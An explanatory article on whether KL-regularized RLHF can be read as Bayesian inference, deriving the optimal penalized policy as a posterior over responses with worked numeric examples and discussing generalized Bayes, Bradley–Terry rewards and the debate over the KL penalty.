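# KL-regularized RLHF as Bayesian inference, and whether this justifies applying singular learning theory to preference training

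## What are preference training and Bayesian updating?

Preference training is a family of methods that adjust a language model according to people's judgements of which responses are better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and said it was trained with RLHF. Bayesian updating is the rule in probability theory for revising a distribution in light of data. The quantity that RLHF maximizes can be interpreted in Bayesian terms, which raises the question of whether theories of Bayesian learning can describe models trained on preferences.

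### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. For a prompt x and a response y made of the tokens y₁, …, yₙ, multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole response:

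π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over a finite but very large set of possible responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to write 24-token continuations, which allows about 10¹¹³ different continuations of a single prompt.

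Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In RLHF the action is a complete response, so the language model is the policy, written π. We write π_w for the policy produced by weights w, the adjustable numbers inside the network, of which the GPT-2 version had 774 million. Training changes w, which changes the distribution over responses. Most formulas below omit the prompt and use π(y) for the probability of a response y, but they apply to each prompt separately.

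### The three steps of RLHF

A language model that has only been pretrained on internet text continues documents. If you ask it for the capital of France, it may well write more quiz questions instead of answering. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions, and the paper became the standard account of RLHF.

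**Supervised fine-tuning.** About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the reference policy, π_ref. The last step starts training from this model and penalizes moving away from it.

**Reward modelling.** For each of about 33,000 further prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Comparisons are easier to collect than scores. Ziegler and colleagues had found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number r(y).

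What connects a number to a comparison is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise. It states that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with probability

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves every prediction unchanged (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The labels are noisy. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

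**Reinforcement learning.** The last step needs no new human labels. The policy starts as a copy of π_ref. In each round, it receives a prompt from a set of about 31,000 and generates a response, which the reward model scores. The algorithm proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. After many rounds, Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

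Current practice is more elaborate. Lambert describes RLHF in 2026 as one part of "post-training", a sequence that often includes reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The mathematics still describes the three-step version.

### Why there is a penalty, and how to measure it

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that if the last step maximized only reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or share it among several if they tied. They call this distribution collapse. The optimum would be the same even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

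In practice the reward is also imperfect. The reward model was trained on responses from policies close to π_ref, and its scores become unreliable on very different text. Ziegler and colleagues say one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy from moving too far from the text where the scores are reliable. In their experiments on writing style, the penalty was also meant to keep the text coherent and on topic, since they had asked people to judge only the style.

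The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The sum runs over all responses y. In words, it is the average of the log-ratio of the two probabilities, taken over responses drawn from π. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. With natural logarithms,

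KL(π‖π_ref) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters (exchanging the two policies in this example gives 0.511), so the divergence is not strictly a distance. Summing over 10¹¹³ responses is infeasible, so practitioners sample responses from the policy and average the log-ratios, which are easy to compute from the two models.

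With the penalty in place, RLHF seeks the policy that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

This is the KL-regularized objective. E[r(y)] is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The number β, the KL coefficient, sets the price of moving away from the reference policy. To see the two terms pull against each other, give response A a reward of 1 and response B a reward of 0:

| Probability of A | Average reward | KL from reference | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 2 |
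|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.716 | 0.164 |
| 1 (collapse) | 1.0 | 0.693 | 0.653 | −0.386 |

At β = 0.5, the policy that gives A a probability of 0.9 scores higher than both the reference policy and a policy that always chooses A. At β = 2, the KL penalty for moving that far from the reference exceeds the gain in reward, so the best policy stays much closer to the reference and gives A a probability of about 0.62.

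Real training runs match this objective only approximately. The objective for the main InstructGPT models had a third term, which rewarded the policy for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues changed β during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value. A growing number of systems have no penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese models, among those whose reinforcement learning omits it, although most implementations of RLHF proper retain it. Omitting the penalty sets β to zero and so removes π_ref from the objective, but the Bayesian reading needs π_ref as its starting point.

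Fan (2026) notes in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* that the same objective covers rewards learned from human preferences and rewards from an automatic check of correctness, with only r(y) differing between the two.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how to revise the probability of a hypothesis h after observing data d:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data under that hypothesis. P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data. P(d) is the evidence, the probability of the data averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Dividing by P(d) makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. "Evidence" is a technical term here and doesn't mean the data itself, as it would in everyday speech.

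Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads nine times in ten, each with prior probability 0.5. The coin lands heads. The likelihood is 0.5 if the coin is fair and 0.9 if it is weighted, so the evidence is 0.5 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.7. The posterior probability that the coin is weighted is 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64.

More tosses make the answer more certain. When observations are independent, their likelihoods multiply, so ten heads in a row raise the probability of the weighted coin to 0.997. Each toss adds a factor to the likelihood, while the prior enters the calculation only once. Statistical theories of Bayesian learning are largely about where the posterior concentrates as the number of observations n grows.

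### Updating responses and updating weights

Bayes' rule requires a probability distribution over a set of hypotheses. For a language model, the hypotheses can be either responses or network weights. Either distribution can be called a "posterior", but they are different mathematical objects.

In the example with responses A and B, suppose a small network has two weights, a and b, and gives A the probability σ(ab). A distribution over responses consists of two numbers that add up to one, and updating it might change them from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.88 and 0.12. A distribution over weights assigns a probability density to every pair (a, b). Each pair determines a policy, with its own probabilities for A and B, so a distribution over weights is a distribution over policies.

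Updating the weights by Bayes' rule requires a prior on the plane and some data, such as 100 observed responses of which 88 are A. The likelihood at each point is the probability that its policy gives to those observations. It is highest where σ(ab) = 0.88, which is very nearly where ab = 2. The pairs (1, 2) and (4, 0.5) both satisfy ab = 2, as do infinitely many others along a curve. They all define the same distribution over responses, so information about responses alone cannot distinguish them. It makes sense only in weight space to ask which part of the curve the posterior favours, or how much volume there is around it.

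In the Bayesian account of RLHF, the prior and posterior are distributions over responses. For Korbak and colleagues, the prior is the original language model's distribution over texts, and the posterior is that distribution reweighted by reward. They then treat training the weights as a way to approximate the posterior, and add that it may be a distribution that no setting of the weights can produce. Fan also first defines a posterior over outputs and then fits a network to it. Training ends with a single setting of the weights w, not a distribution over weights.

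In the literature on learning in neural networks, the posterior is usually a distribution over weights rather than outputs. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, define Bayesian learning as how the posterior p(w | Dₙ) over weights changes as the number n of data points in the dataset Dₙ increases. The two kinds of posterior are easy to confuse because Fan calls the reweighted distribution over outputs a "Gibbs posterior", and Elliott and colleagues use the same phrase for a distribution over weights.

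Two results connect preference training to Bayes' rule. The policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective has the form of a posterior over responses, with the reference policy as the prior. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, minimizes a negative log-likelihood of the preference labels. Singular learning theory is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many settings of the weights define the same distribution, as in the two-weight network. Its posteriors are distributions over weights rather than responses. Does it apply to preference training, and do these two results give any reason to think so?

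## Why is the best KL-penalized policy a Bayesian posterior?

A single policy maximizes the KL-regularized objective, and it has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Under the target policy, each response's probability is its reference probability times its exponentiated reward, divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. This formula has the form of Bayes' rule, where π_ref takes the place of the prior, exp(r(y)/β) the likelihood, and Z the evidence.

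### Deriving the formula

Write J(π) for the objective. As a sum over responses, it is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Both sums weight each response by π(y), so they can be combined. Taking out a factor of −β gives

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the bracket collapses into a single logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) )

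This is almost a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the values in the inner denominator add up to Z instead of one. But that denominator equals Z · π*(y), and substituting this moves log Z outside the sum:

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The policy π now appears only in the last term, which is zero at π = π* and negative for every other policy. This follows because log u ≤ u − 1, with equality only at u = 1, and we can set u = π*(y)/π(y) and average over π. So π* is the only policy that maximizes the objective, and the maximum is β · log Z.

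Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) prove this in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They note that Ziegler and colleagues had stated the best policy three years earlier without deriving it. The original penalty measures the policy's divergence from the reference policy, while the KL(π‖π*) in the identity measures its divergence from the target.

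When there are many prompts, each has its own target and its own constant, which *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as Z(x). Computing Z exactly would mean summing over every possible response. Comparing two responses to the same prompt doesn't require it, because Z cancels:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

The ratio depends on the rewards only through their difference, so the arbitrary constant that the Bradley–Terry model leaves in the reward has no effect on the target. Solving the formula for r(y) expresses the reward in terms of the two policies, and DPO starts from that step.

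### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy favours A, the reward favours C, and β = 1.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | |
| exp(r/β) | 1 | 2.718 | 7.389 | |
| Reference × exp(r/β) | 0.700 | 0.544 | 0.739 | Z = 1.983 |
| Target π* | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 1 |

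The reference policy makes A seven times as probable as C. The reward multiplies the odds of C over A by e², or about 7.389, so C narrowly becomes the most probable response.

The average reward under π* is 1.0196 and its divergence from the reference is 0.3352, so the objective is 0.6844. That equals log Z, as the derivation requires. For any other policy, the objective falls short of 0.6844 by exactly that policy's divergence from π*:

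| Policy (A, B, C) | Objective | KL(π‖π*) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.4000 | 0.2844 | 0.6844 |
| Equal (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.6757 | 0.0087 | 0.6844 |
| Always C (0, 0, 1) | −0.3026 | 0.9870 | 0.6844 |
| Target π* | 0.6844 | 0 | 0.6844 |

We can also see why π* is the optimum by comparing the responses' penalized rewards. A response's penalized reward is its reward minus its share of the penalty, β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)). This is 0 + 0.684 for A, 1 − 0.316 for B, and 2 − 1.316 for C, so all three equal 0.684. If one response had a higher penalized reward than another, we could improve the objective by moving a little probability from the other to it, but at π* they are all equal.

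### How the KL coefficient changes the target

Lowering β gives the same rewards more weight. At β = 0.5, the factors for A, B and C are 1, 7.39 and 54.6, and Z = 7.638. The average reward is 1.6232 and the divergence is 1.2133, so the objective is 1.6232 − 0.5 · 1.2133 = 1.0165, which again equals β · log Z.

| β | π*(A) | π*(B) | π*(C) | Average reward | Maximum objective, β · log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
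| 10 | 0.671 | 0.212 | 0.117 | 0.446 | 0.423 |
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 1.020 | 0.684 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.193 | 0.715 | 1.623 | 1.017 |
| 0.1 | <0.001 | <0.001 | >0.999 | 2.000 | 1.770 |

As β grows, every factor exp(r/β) approaches 1, so the target approaches the reference policy. As β shrinks to zero, all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward, which is the distribution collapse that the penalty was meant to prevent. Even in this limit, the reference policy determines how tied responses share the probability. If B and C both had a reward of 2, B would get two-thirds and C one-third, keeping their original ratio of 2 to 1. With no penalty, any split between them would be equally good.

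The values of β used in practice can be small enough to bring the policy close to collapse. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward to have a standard deviation of 1 over responses from the reference policy, and in their summarization experiments they set β to 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. At β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At β = 0.03, the factor is about 3 × 10¹⁴. A posterior this concentrated retains little of the prior's variety unless many responses have nearly equal rewards.

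No finite reward can make the optimal policy give a response that the reference policy never gives. If a fourth response D has reference probability 0 and a reward of 1,000, then π*(D) = 0 · exp(1000/β) / Z = 0. Any policy that gave D a positive probability would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference, and so an infinite penalty. Similarly, under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with zero prior probability has zero posterior probability. In practice, a language model rarely assigns a token a probability of exactly zero, so enough reward can make even a very unlikely response probable. Offsetting each factor of ten in improbability takes about 2.3β of reward. At β = 0.1, a response with reference probability 10⁻³⁰ needs about 7 more units of reward than a response with reference probability near 1 to become equally probable under π*.

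### The optimality event and the evidence lower bound

So far the match with Bayes' rule is only formal. For the rule to apply literally, exp(r(y)/β) must be proportional to the probability of some event given the response y. In their Bayesian account of RLHF, Korbak, Perez and Buckley use the event that a yes-or-no variable O, which they call optimality, is true. They set the probability of this event given y to exp(r(y)), with β = 1, and assume that rewards are never positive, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

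The construction comes from Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, who points out that the restriction on rewards costs very little. If the rewards have a maximum r_max, subtracting it from all of them makes them non-positive and leaves the problem unchanged. For any β, this gives

P(O | y) = exp( (r(y) − r_max) / β )

In the example at β = 1, the event O has probability 0.135 given A, 0.368 given B and 1 given C. The average of these, weighted by the reference probabilities, is P(O) = 0.2683. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of C is 0.1 · 1 / 0.2683 = 0.373. This is the same value as before because subtracting the maximum reward divides Z and every numerator by e².

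The event has a plain meaning for some rewards. In an example from Korbak, Perez and Buckley, r(y) is the log-probability that a text y is inoffensive, so exp(r(y)) is the probability that it is inoffensive. The target at β = 1 is then the original language model conditioned on inoffensiveness. A reward model fitted to human comparisons has no such event, and whether its exponentiated score counts as evidence is disputed.

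Given the event O, the objective itself also has a Bayesian reading. Start with the log of the evidence, and multiply and divide each term by π(y), the probability under whatever policy is being trained:

log P(O) = log Σ π(y) · [ π_ref(y) · P(O | y) / π(y) ]

The sum is now an average over responses drawn from π. The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

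log P(O) ≥ Σ π(y) · log[ π_ref(y) · P(O | y) / π(y) ] = ( J(π) − r_max ) / β

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Apart from constants, it is the KL-regularized objective, so the same policy maximizes both. The gap between the two sides is KL(π‖π*). In the example, log P(O) is −1.3156. The reference policy gives a bound of 0.4 − 2 = −1.6, and the target gives 0.6844 − 2 = −1.3156, so its gap is zero.

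Statisticians maximize an ELBO when finding a posterior would take too much computation. In this method, called variational inference, they choose a family of manageable distributions and search it for the member with the highest ELBO. In RLHF, the family consists of the policies the network can produce, one for each setting of the weights.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley also conclude that the KL penalty is what makes RLHF work and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for it. They argue that reinforcement learning without the penalty leads to distribution collapse, while other methods that match a target distribution succeed even though they aren't reinforcement learning. This is a reasonable argument for thinking explicitly about the target distribution. But the equivalence cannot show that π* is a good target, because it holds for every reward function, including bad ones.

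### Where the idea came from

The link between optimal control and inference predates language models. A controller steers a system to minimize a total penalty, while an estimator infers the system's hidden state from noisy measurements. Rudolf Kalman found in 1960 that the two problems have matching equations for linear systems with Gaussian noise. Extending this match to other systems proved difficult.

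Todorov's 2008 paper *General duality between optimal control and estimation* extended this duality by relating probabilities to exponentiated costs. In its discrete version, a system left alone moves between states with certain "passive" probabilities. A controller can choose different probabilities, but it incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence of its choice from the passive ones, and it cannot use transitions whose passive probability is zero. The best control is the passive distribution reweighted by the exponential of minus the future cost. Replacing the passive dynamics with π_ref and the future cost with −r/β gives the formula for π*.

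Todorov also found that only some control problems have a matching estimation problem, and his discrete construction relies on the cost being a KL divergence of this kind. The result for language models also depends on the form of the penalty. If the penalty were KL(π_ref‖π), with the distributions swapped, the best policy would be β · π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)), where c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Since c depends on the prior and on the rewards of all the other responses, the factor multiplying the prior, β / (c − r(y)), would no longer behave like a likelihood that depends only on the response y.

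The identity for β · log Z also has an older source. In *Information Theoretic views of Path Integral Control*, Theodorou and Todorov connect KL control to earlier work on the duality between free energy and relative entropy. Relative entropy is another name for KL divergence, and free energy in this setting is log Z up to sign and scale. In singular learning theory, "free energy" refers to an integral over weights, whereas Z here is a sum over responses.

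Levine's tutorial gathered this line of work under the name "control as inference". His version attaches an optimality variable to every time step and conditions on all of them being true. It usually takes a uniform prior over actions. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, notes that with a uniform prior the KL penalty reduces to a bonus for entropy, or randomness. RLHF instead has an informative prior, a language model that already writes fluently. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) also places Levine's framework in Todorov's tradition, but argues that it has a shortcoming as an account of learning to control an unknown system.

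Natasha Jaques and colleagues brought KL control to sequence generation in 2017, using it to train models that produced melodies and molecules. Ziegler and colleagues later applied their approach to human preferences about text.

### What a trained network reaches

The derivation allowed π to be any distribution over responses, including distributions that the network cannot produce. A target is realizable if some setting of the weights reproduces it exactly.

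Suppose, in the example, that a very small network can raise or lower the probability of A but always keeps B twice as probable as C. It cannot produce the target π* = (0.353, 0.274, 0.373). The best policy it can reach at β = 1 is (0.381, 0.413, 0.206), which ranks C last although the target ranks it first. This policy's objective J is 0.609, compared with 0.684 for π*, and the shortfall of 0.076 is its divergence from π*. The identity J = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*) still holds for this network, so training still amounts to finding the reachable policy with the smallest divergence from the target.

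The order of the two distributions in that divergence matters because the restricted network cannot represent π*. If it could, minimizing either KL(π‖π*) or KL(π*‖π) would give π*. In the restricted network, minimizing KL(π‖π*) gives A a probability of 0.381, while minimizing KL(π*‖π) gives it 0.353. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues study methods that minimize KL(π*‖π) and show that these are not equivalent to maximizing an average reward.

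A reachable target is useful only if the training algorithm finds it. The algorithm maximizes a penalized reward, r(y) − β · log(π_w(y)/π_ref(y)). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which gives the reward model's score at the end of the response and spreads the penalty over the tokens. The token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response. Unlike an ordinary reward, this one depends on the weights being trained. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues show that the extra term this adds to the gradient averages to zero, so the standard policy-gradient method still optimizes the right objective.

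Ziegler and colleagues measured how close training gets to the optimal policy. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, using a classifier's estimate of how positive a text was as the reward, so they knew the reward exactly. To estimate the best attainable reward, they drew many continuations from the reference policy and reweighted them by exp(r/β). After training on 2 million continuations, the number in their main experiments, the policy was still well short of the optimum. More training closed most of the gap. They could make this comparison only for policies fairly close to the reference, because at larger divergences the optimal policy favours responses that almost never appear in samples from the reference policy.

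They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences from the reference. For a given reward and β, only one policy is optimal, and it has a single divergence from the reference. If those runs used the same reward function, they cannot all have reached that policy. The formula describes the optimal policy, and a trained model may differ from it.

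Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic observed in 2022 that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the reference policy during RLHF training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley mention this pattern, but their account doesn't explain it. The formula for π* produces the pattern close to the reference policy. If v is the variance of the reward under the reference, then for large β, π* gains about v/β in average reward at a divergence of about v/(2β²), so the gain is about √(2v · KL). At β = 10 in the three-response example, this approximation gives a gain of 0.045, and the true gain is 0.046. The approximation fails for large divergences, and it describes the optimal policies for different values of β, whereas Bai and colleagues observed policies in the middle of training.

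### Sampling from the posterior without training

π* is defined by the reference policy and the reward alone, so we can sample responses from it without changing any weights. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which draws responses from the reference policy and keeps each response y with probability P(O | y). The kept responses follow π* exactly. In the example, this method keeps about 27% of the draws at β = 1 and 14% at β = 0.5. For long texts and small β, it would discard almost every draw.

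*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses a more efficient method for agents, which are language models that take a series of actions, such as searching an online shop. The method is meant to optimize models that companies offer only through an interface, where outsiders cannot adjust the weights. The posterior is over trajectories, the whole sequences of states that an agent passes through, and the existing agent supplies the prior.

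The method first runs the agent many times and trains a small separate network to predict how much reward is still to come from a given state. It then runs several copies of the agent in parallel and, after each step, adjusts each trajectory's weight according to whether its prospects have improved or worsened. At chosen steps it resamples, which duplicates promising trajectories and tends to eliminate poor ones. This is sequential Monte Carlo, a long-established technique for tracking changing systems. With exact predictions, the weighted trajectories would converge to π* as the number of copies grew.

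The predictions are approximate. The ideal quantity is the logarithm of the average exponentiated future reward, but Hwang and colleagues train their network on the plain future reward because that takes less computation. They also often want one good trajectory, so they may keep the one with the highest reward instead of drawing at random from the posterior. With those shortcuts, the method outperformed prompting in simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks. Given enough computation, it also outperformed GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that does change the weights.

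The Bayesian account is more complicated for agents than for single responses, because a website or a user may reply unpredictably, whereas the outcome of adding a token to a text is certain. Levine shows that conditioning on optimality then changes the probabilities of the environment's replies as well as the agent's actions, as if the agent could partly control those replies. The resulting policy takes excessive risks. Hwang and colleagues include the environment's behaviour in their prior, so their posterior also favours lucky replies. An agent that acts only once cannot discard unlucky runs, as a sampler can in a simulation.

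## In what sense is exponentiated reward evidence?

Korbak and colleagues call exp(r(y)/β) the evidence that the reward function provides, but nobody observes the optimality event O in RLHF. The derivation assumes that O occurred, for every prompt and every reward function. When a coin lands heads, by contrast, someone observes the result, and the probability of heads under each hypothesis determines how far to revise their beliefs. The algebra works whether O is observed or assumed, but it is unclear whether the word "evidence" adds anything to it.

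### Differences from an ordinary update

The data in RLHF are the human comparisons, which are used to estimate the reward r before the last step begins. If a person prefers B to A, some reward functions become more plausible and others less so. The comparison doesn't show which response is true, because a request for a poem about rain, for example, has no true response. Ten times as many comparisons would improve the estimate of r, but they would not narrow π* the way more observations narrow a posterior. π* narrows when the engineer chooses a smaller β.

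The scale of the reward is also a free choice, since doubling both β and every reward leaves π* unchanged. At β = 0.1, exp(r/β) is exp(r) raised to the tenth power, which is the weight that ten independent observations would carry if each had likelihood exp(r), although nobody made ten observations. Some systems adjust β to reach a chosen divergence from the reference. Lambert describes a controller used by Ziegler and colleagues that changed β by up to 2% per update, raising it when the divergence was above a target and lowering it when the divergence was below. A designer who does this first decides how far the posterior should lie from the prior, and then adjusts the likelihood to match. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account currently offers little help in choosing such settings.

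An ordinary Bayesian who was unsure of the reward function would average over the plausible ones. RLHF usually exponentiates a single fitted reward model, including its errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the model overrates a response by e, the error multiplies the response's weight in the target by exp(e/β). At β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 multiplies the response's relative probability by about 148. If the errors of n reward models are independent and cancel on average, averaging the models shrinks the remaining loss in proportion to 1/√n. Averaging does not reduce errors that the models share, and models fine-tuned from the same base often share them. Uncertainty matters even more when a system has to explore to learn what earns reward. For that setting, *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic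 Inference* shows that the popular inference approximation "can perform poorly in even very basic problems".

The prior is unusual too. If π_ref gives response A a probability of 0.7, the reference model writes A seven times in ten, but this need not reflect a belief that A has a 70% chance of being the best answer. A cliché, for example, can have a high prior just because people write it often.

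Finally, Z does not measure evidence in the way that P(d) does for a coin. Bayesians compare models by the probability each gives to the data. Z cannot be used to compare two reward functions in this way, because subtracting a constant from every reward changes Z without changing π*.

### General Bayesian updating

The best defence of the Bayesian reading accepts that there is no likelihood and argues that none is needed. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, consider someone who wants to learn about a quantity θ, such as a median, without modelling the whole distribution of the data. This person can state a prior over θ and a loss l(θ, x), which measures how badly a value θ fits an observation x. They propose choosing the distribution ν that minimizes

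average of l(θ, x) under ν + KL(ν‖prior)

The minimizer is the prior multiplied by exp(−l(θ, x)) and normalized. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this is Bayes' rule. If θ is a response y and the loss is −r(y)/β, the quantity being minimized is the RLHF objective divided by −β, and the minimizer is π*.

The KL term follows from a coherence condition. Updating on one piece of information and then another must give the same result as updating on both at once, with their losses added. Bissiri and colleagues prove that, within a broad class of divergences, only KL satisfies this condition.

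The three-response example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Split its rewards between two reward models, one that gives B a reward of 1 and another that gives C a reward of 2, with zero for everything else. Either optimize their sum, or optimize the first and use the result as the reference policy for the second. With β = 1, the optimal policies are:

| Penalty | Both rewards at once (A, B, C) | One after the other (A, B, C) |
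|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖π_ref), as in RLHF | 0.353, 0.274, 0.373 | 0.353, 0.274, 0.373 |
| KL(π_ref‖π), the reverse | 0.319, 0.167, 0.514 | 0.228, 0.211, 0.562 |

This argument supports exponentiating the reward. If a rule adjusts a distribution using scores, and the result must not depend on how the scores are batched, the rule can take few other forms.

It is less clear that the result is a belief. In the main case that Bissiri and colleagues discuss, θ has a correct value, the one with the lowest average loss over the real population, and more data should bring the posterior closer to it. Responses have no correct value in this sense. RLHF is closer to their treatment of information that has no probability model, such as an expert's remark that θ is close to zero. They would represent the remark by a loss such as wθ², for some positive weight w. A reward model's scores resemble such a remark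 about responses. But the user then has to choose w, just as the user chooses β in RLHF. Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to set w, such as stating how many observations the prior is worth, but don't advocate any one of them.

In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) dispute the interpretation of loss-based updates as belief updates. They prove that such an update is ordinary conditioning only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Any other loss gives what they call a decision posterior, a randomized rule for choosing actions. The prior is then a default rule, and the KL term penalizes departures from it.

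RLHF can formally pass their test, because the optimality event O supplies a likelihood. But anyone can define such an event for any reward function with a maximum, so passing is weak evidence that O stands for anything. The decision reading seems to fit RLHF better. In that reading, the reference policy is a default way of answering, and π* is a randomized one that scores higher.

### Reward as the strength of a preference

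The Bradley–Terry model gives a more concrete interpretation of exp(r(y)) as the strength of a response. The odds that one response beats another are the ratio of their strengths. In the Plackett–Luce model, the usual extension to longer lists, a person picks each item with probability proportional to its strength.

If a person picks one response from a long list sampled from the reference policy, the distribution of the picked response approaches π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)) / Z as the list grows. This is π* at β = 1. Here the likelihood is proportional to the exponentiated reward, and the event is a choice that someone could observe.

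This interpretation holds only when β = 1 and the reward is in Bradley–Terry units. Suppose the reference policy writes two responses equally often and 60% of people prefer the first. At β = 1, the target policy writes the first response 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so 98.3% of the time, because the odds of 1.5 are raised to the tenth power. With a small β, the policy almost always writes the response that a modest majority prefers, even if no individual rater prefers it that strongly.

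Designers could also choose rewards that do correspond to events. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a report on using language models as predictors, recommends asking people for the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. The report warns that other rewards make it unclear what the model is being conditioned on. For example, rewarding scenes that people find beautiful could amount to conditioning on a beautiful world, or on an author who wants the rater's approval.

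### Does the Bayesian view explain the penalty?

Korbak and colleagues claim that the Bayesian view explains why RLHF needs the KL penalty, which prevents distribution collapse. They think collapse is undesirable even for tasks such as translation, where one good answer seems enough. A model with a full distribution can express uncertainty, and the single most probable output is often poor.

In online discussion of the argument, critics replied that the best action is usually not random, so converging on one response is often the right outcome. Someone who wants ten different poems can reward variety directly. On this view, the penalty helps optimization by keeping the policy exploring and by slowing its movement so that the reward model can stay accurate. Defenders answered that no reward model deserves that much trust, so the distribution of human text should still influence the policy.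 They also argued that a model meant to predict text, rather than to act, has good reason to stay close to its original distribution.

Neither view follows from the mathematics alone. McAlinn and Takanashi point out that for anyone who ranks randomized rules by expected utility, always taking a single best action is optimal. A spread-out π* is the unique optimum only for someone who also penalizes departures from the baseline. The two sides disagree about whether to include that penalty and whether it is more than a guard against bad rewards.

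There is also evidence that the objective is not the only cause of collapse. Khalifa and colleagues (2021) rewarded a language model for texts containing the word "Paris". The model came to repeat the word as often as possible, although one mention earned the full reward. Many varied texts would have scored just as well, so the unpenalized objective allowed this collapse without requiring it, and the training process must have contributed.

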